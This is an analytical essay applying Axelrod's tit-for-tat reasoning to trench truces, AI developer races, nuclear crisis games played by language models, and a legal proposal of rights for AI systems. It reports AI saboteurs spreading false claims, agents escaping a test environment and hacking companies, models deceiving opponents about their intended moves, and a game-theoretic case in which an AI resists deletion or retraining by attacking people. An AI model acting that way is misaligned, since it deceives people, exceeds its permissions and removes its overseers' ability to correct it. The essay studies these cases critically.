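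Ng and Shen attribute the failure of paid punishment to free riding, with each agent leaving the cost to others, but this can't fully explain the result. If agents had just left the option unused, the market should have done about as well as the one with no added rule. Instead it earned far less, even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived. Either the honest agents were punishing each other or the threat of punishment made them trade less.

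Ng and Shen then replaced the crude cheats in the mediated market with language models instructed to sabotage it, and rewrote the instructions six times to make them more harmful. The most harmful version cut honest agents' gains by 13.3 percent. The saboteurs using it told agents about real trades and added false claims about their partners' motives, which nobody could check. The first version raised honest agents' gains by 14 percent, about the same as the gap between the mediator and the second-best rule. They ran each condition only once, so chance may explain some of the ranking in the table.

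## From tournaments to real rivalries

Axelrod also had the Cold War in mind. He begins his book by asking how severely the United States should punish the Soviet Union for a hostile act, and one of his first examples is the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. If the United States carried on as usual, the Soviet Union might try something similar elsewhere, but cooperating less risked a cycle of retaliation that would be hard to end.

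The argument for playing like tit for tat in such a rivalry is short. Both rivals do better if both show restraint, but either can gain in the short run by harming the other. If they will go on dealing with each other, each can make an attack unprofitable by answering it in kind. Each should therefore begin with restraint, answer attacks promptly and in proportion, and stop when the other side does. This advice now reaches beyond governments to companies that develop AI, and to people and AI systems as possible rivals of each other. It rests on six premises:

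- The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.
- The same parties meet again.
- Each side can see what the other did.
- A loss can be recovered.
- Neither side can end the game.
- Power stays roughly equal.

Axelrod's tournaments built all six into the rules. Real rivalries can break any of them.

### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's main historical case is the Western Front in the First World War, where many opposing battalions avoided killing each other between major battles. He relied on the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had read diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions.

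Some truces began when both sides brought up rations at the same hour after dark and left each other alone. Others began when the weather was too bad for fighting and continued after it improved. The high commands punished soldiers who arranged truces openly, so the two sides learned to cooperate without words. German snipers fired at cottage walls until they had cut a hole, which showed the British that the Germans were holding back by choice. When one side broke an understanding, the other often fired two or three shots for every one it had received, which was harsher than tit for tat. Axelrod thinks these exchanges died down partly because many of the shots missed.

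The truces broke down when headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers had been able to fake other kinds of aggression. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land. But a raid produced either prisoners or casualties, so nobody could fake one, and the battalions could no longer decide how hard to retaliate.

### Are the payoffs a prisoner's dilemma?

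Axelrod, not Ashworth, described the trenches as a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that weakening the enemy always benefited a battalion, because a major battle might come, so shooting to kill was the better choice in the short run whatever the other side did.

This is open to doubt. Killing a few men in a quiet sector brought a small and distant benefit, while a soldier who took careful aim might expose himself to fire. If holding fire was also the safer choice at the time, soldiers had little temptation to shoot, and reciprocity had little to overcome. The best evidence for Axelrod's view is that soldiers displayed their marksmanship and retaliated threefold, which they would have had less reason to do if they had not expected the enemy to take advantage of weakness.

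The payoffs also changed as the truces went on, because men who had spared each other began to care about each other's safety. Axelrod tells of a German from a Saxon unit who climbed onto his parapet to apologize for a salvo and blamed the Prussian artillery. After the raids began, the men wanted revenge. The generals had different payoffs. The Allies expected Germany to run out of men first, so they counted equal losses as a gain. At the generals' level the war was close to zero-sum, and restraint could not benefit both sides at once.

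The same question arises for AI developers. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) makes the comparison in its headline. A developer that slows down alone falls behind, but all of them might be safer if they all slowed down. However, a developer also suffers from any disaster it causes, and if the danger is large enough, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers have Axelrod's payoffs, with racing as defection, and racing also creates a risk of disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by X points on average. The result depends on X and on whether a second racer adds to the danger.

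| Average cost of the risk (X) | One racer is as dangerous as two | Each racer adds X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken: each does best by doing the opposite of the other |
| 3 | Stag hunt: each does best by doing the same as the other | Slowing down is best whatever the other does |

In a stag hunt, a developer that knows the others have slowed down has no reason to race, so it needs reassurance more than a threat. Developers may also disagree about how large the danger is. One that thinks it is small is in a prisoner's dilemma even if its rival is not, and reassurance alone won't stop it from racing.

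### Do the rivals meet again, and can they see what happened?

Battalions changed places with their reserves about every eight days, so the same soldiers did not face each other continuously. The truces survived because the departing unit explained the local understandings to its replacement. Treaties and permanent officials can likewise pass understandings from one elected government to the next.

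It is harder to be sure that AI developers will meet again on the same terms. They release new models often, so each has many chances to respond to the others. But a developer that expects the next generation of models to decide the contest is in effect playing its last round, and the threat of later retaliation can't deter it, even if its expectation is wrong.

Retaliation also requires each side to see what the other did. Governments have sometimes managed this by agreement. New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a law review article, cites it as an example of trust built on repeated exchanges of information. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, while saying that it would keep to the limits, and the United States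 withheld some of its own data in return. The response was proportionate, but it left both sides with less of the information that reciprocity depends on.

Outsiders can count missile silos from a satellite, but they have no comparable way to see what a company is training on its computers. This is a large part of what AI workers asked governments to fix in 2026. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI work (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers, including some senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

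The statement's signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026), who counted 1,324 signatories, says they are concerned about strong competitive pressure while AI is speeding up its own development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they are asking for a way to coordinate later, not a slowdown now.

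The statement therefore committed no company to anything, and a developer that meant to keep racing could have let its staff sign. It makes more sense as an attempt to make conditional cooperation possible. If developers could verify each other's training, each could agree to slow down as long as the others did. None of them can safely do that while the others' work is hidden.

### When a loss can't be recovered

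In a tournament, a player that opens with cooperation against a defector loses one point. With ten rounds to play, that risk is worth taking if the chance of meeting a reciprocator is above 1/17. Suppose instead that being exploited once costs an extra L points, because the victim loses territory, a technological lead or many lives. Compared with always defecting, tit for tat still gains 2n − 4 points over n rounds against a reciprocator, but it now loses 1 + L against a defector. Opening with cooperation pays when

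p(2n − 4) > (1 − p)(1 + L), which simplifies to p > (1 + L)/(2n − 3 + L).

| Extra loss (L) | 10 rounds | 50 rounds | 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 41% | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 86% | 51% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 91% | 72% |

With ten rounds and L at 100, two reciprocators who are each 80 percent sure of the other will both defect, and each will take the other's defection as proof that its caution was right. Cooperation can therefore fail even when no exploiter is present. More rounds make cooperation easier, but with an extra loss of 1,000 points it still requires a good deal of trust, even with 200 rounds to come.

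Making the opening move smaller can lower the threshold, which is the idea behind Osgood's announced concessions. If the first of ten rounds has a tenth of the usual stakes, so that L falls from 100 to 10, the threshold drops from 86 to 36 percent. But an exploiter can wait for the next round, when it can inflict the full loss. Small steps are safest when no later step is large enough to be ruinous, which isn't always possible. A country can dismantle its warheads a few at a time, for example, but giving up the last few leaves it with none.

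In the trenches, losses were recoverable only for the battalion as a whole. Replacements for dead soldiers kept it going, so as a player it could survive a betrayal and retaliate.

AI developers have had some recoverable failures too. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026, that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, and later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Developers can learn from failures like this one, as players do in a repeated game, but the advice to wait and respond is of no use for a failure that nobody survives.

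### When one side can end the game

A loss can be permanent and still leave the victim able to retaliate. If it doesn't, tit for tat's threat is empty. Suppose that a surprise defection has a chance k of knocking out the other player, and that the winner then collects 3 points a round, as much as cooperation would have earned. If the attack fails, both players defect from then on. Steady cooperation does at least as well as attacking when

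3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w(1 + 2k)/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 1/(2 − k).

Without knockouts, the threshold is the familiar one half. It rises to two-thirds when an attack succeeds half the time and to 0.91 when it succeeds nine times in ten. If a surprise attack always succeeds, the prospect of future rounds cannot deter it. Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines for this reason. Forces that can survive a first strike keep k low, so agreements that protect them can do more for cooperation than agreements that only reduce the number of weapons.

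Kenneth Payne, who had run prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models with Alloui-Cros, later put models in a setting where either side could win outright. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both models announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going further than the model intended, and only the side that made the move knew when this was an accident.

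At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 percent of games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives a figure of about 75 percent, which is close to the average of the three models' individual rates.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
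|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that gave something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest move any of them made, returning to the positions held before the crisis, accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

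GPT-5.2 escalated more when games had a known ending. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost to both other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used them in every game. Before one final strike, it had a record of threatening more than it did, and Gemini expected it to hold back again. Claude exploited trust differently, because its behavior at low levels of conflict was a misleading guide to what it did later. Its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels, but exceeded them 70 percent of the time in the middle range.

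These results are weaker evidence of how AI systems would behave in a real crisis than they appear. Payne's rules moved territory toward whichever side had escalated further, and a lead of five points won the game. A model that made a concession therefore lost ground unless its opponent conceded too, and the score did not reward peace. The instructions also favored force. In one scenario the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that their country would lose its allies if it backed down. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two, and 21 games is a small sample.

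In the long prisoner's dilemma games that Payne ran earlier, models from the same companies cooperated in most rounds. The crisis games show that such models can play quite differently when a rival's loss is their gain and a big enough lead ends the contest.

### When power is unequal

Retaliation deters a stronger player only if it hurts. Suppose the weaker side's retaliation leaves the stronger one with P points a round instead of the usual 1. Steady cooperation then matches or beats permanent defection only when w is at least 2/(5 − P). This threshold is 0.8 when P is 2.5. When P reaches 3, the stronger side loses nothing by defecting forever.

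In trench warfare, artillery crews were far behind the lines and much less exposed to retaliation than the infantry, so they had less reason to respect a truce. The infantry befriended the artillery's forward observers and gave them food, hoping they would not start trouble. Other benefits can replace the threat of retaliation, but only if the weaker party has something the stronger one wants.

Shifts in power cause another problem. Salib and Goldstein use an example in which war would destroy 20 percent of everything and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40 percent from a war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. But suppose one side would win nine times out of ten today and expects only an even chance later. War now is worth 72 percent to it, and no later deal can give it more than 60, because the other side could expect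 40 from fighting. Setting aside what it earns in the meantime, it does better to attack now unless peace makes the total at least a fifth larger. Tit for tat does not solve this, because the stronger side is reacting to what the other may become rather than to anything it has done.

### Rights for AI systems as a way out

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that people and AI systems could end up in this position. They discuss AI systems that are about as capable as people and have goals that partly conflict with their owners'. Current law lets the owner delete or retrain such a system, and the owner has good reason to replace it with one that serves the owner better. The system therefore has reason to resist. Each side also has reason to disable the other permanently, since a rival that was only weakened could strike back. The payoffs they use as an illustration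 form a prisoner's dilemma.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | 5,000 for people, 0 for the AI |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 for people, 5,000 for the AI | 3,000 each |

Threatening the AI with punishment adds nothing, because it already expects deletion. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because a successful attacker would leave no court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would work on its own. In their model, people would still exploit the AI, but would give up enough that it gets more than 1,000 by obeying. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Both conditions can hold when the payoff from a one-sided attack is 5,000, but not when it is 3,999. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later.

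They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce a contract of that size, so neither side has to risk everything on the other's good faith. If each trade earns each side 3 points, 1,667 trades earn more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

That figure makes the case look stronger than it is. In their model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, whatever it had already gained from trade. If it could keep those gains, only future trades would count against attacking, and they would have to be worth 5,000 at every point. With a chance w of another trade each time, this requires

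3/(1 − w) ≥ 5,000, or w ≥ 0.9994.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. If the discount factor is below 0.9994, however, no number of trades is enough to sustain cooperation.

Profitable trade does not remove the temptation to strike out of fear either. As Salib and Goldstein recognize, the new game is a stag hunt, in which mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If lasting trade is worth V points to each side, a player should trade rather than attack when the chance that the other will trade is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). That threshold is 17 percent when V is 10,000, 50 percent when it is 6,000, and almost 100 percent when trade is worth barely more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would help by giving each side a visible sign of what the other intends.

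They answer several objections. One is that law won't matter because both sides will do whatever benefits them. They reply that judges, police officers and company managers mostly follow existing law, which treats AI systems as property, and that changing it takes time that a crisis may not allow. Another objection is that human work will lose its value, leaving people nothing to trade. They argue that AI systems could be better at every task and still gain by leaving some tasks, such as maintaining data centers, to people and using their own computing time for something more valuable.

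The most serious objection is that wealth would make AI systems more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on not building up the means to harm people, and would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They accept that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, since it could win without losses and would gain little from trade.

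There is evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could copy itself or expect to outgrow the other within a few years, as AIs might. The direct evidence on AI traders is mixed, since contracts helped language models in *CoopEval* but not in Ng and Shen's simulated market.
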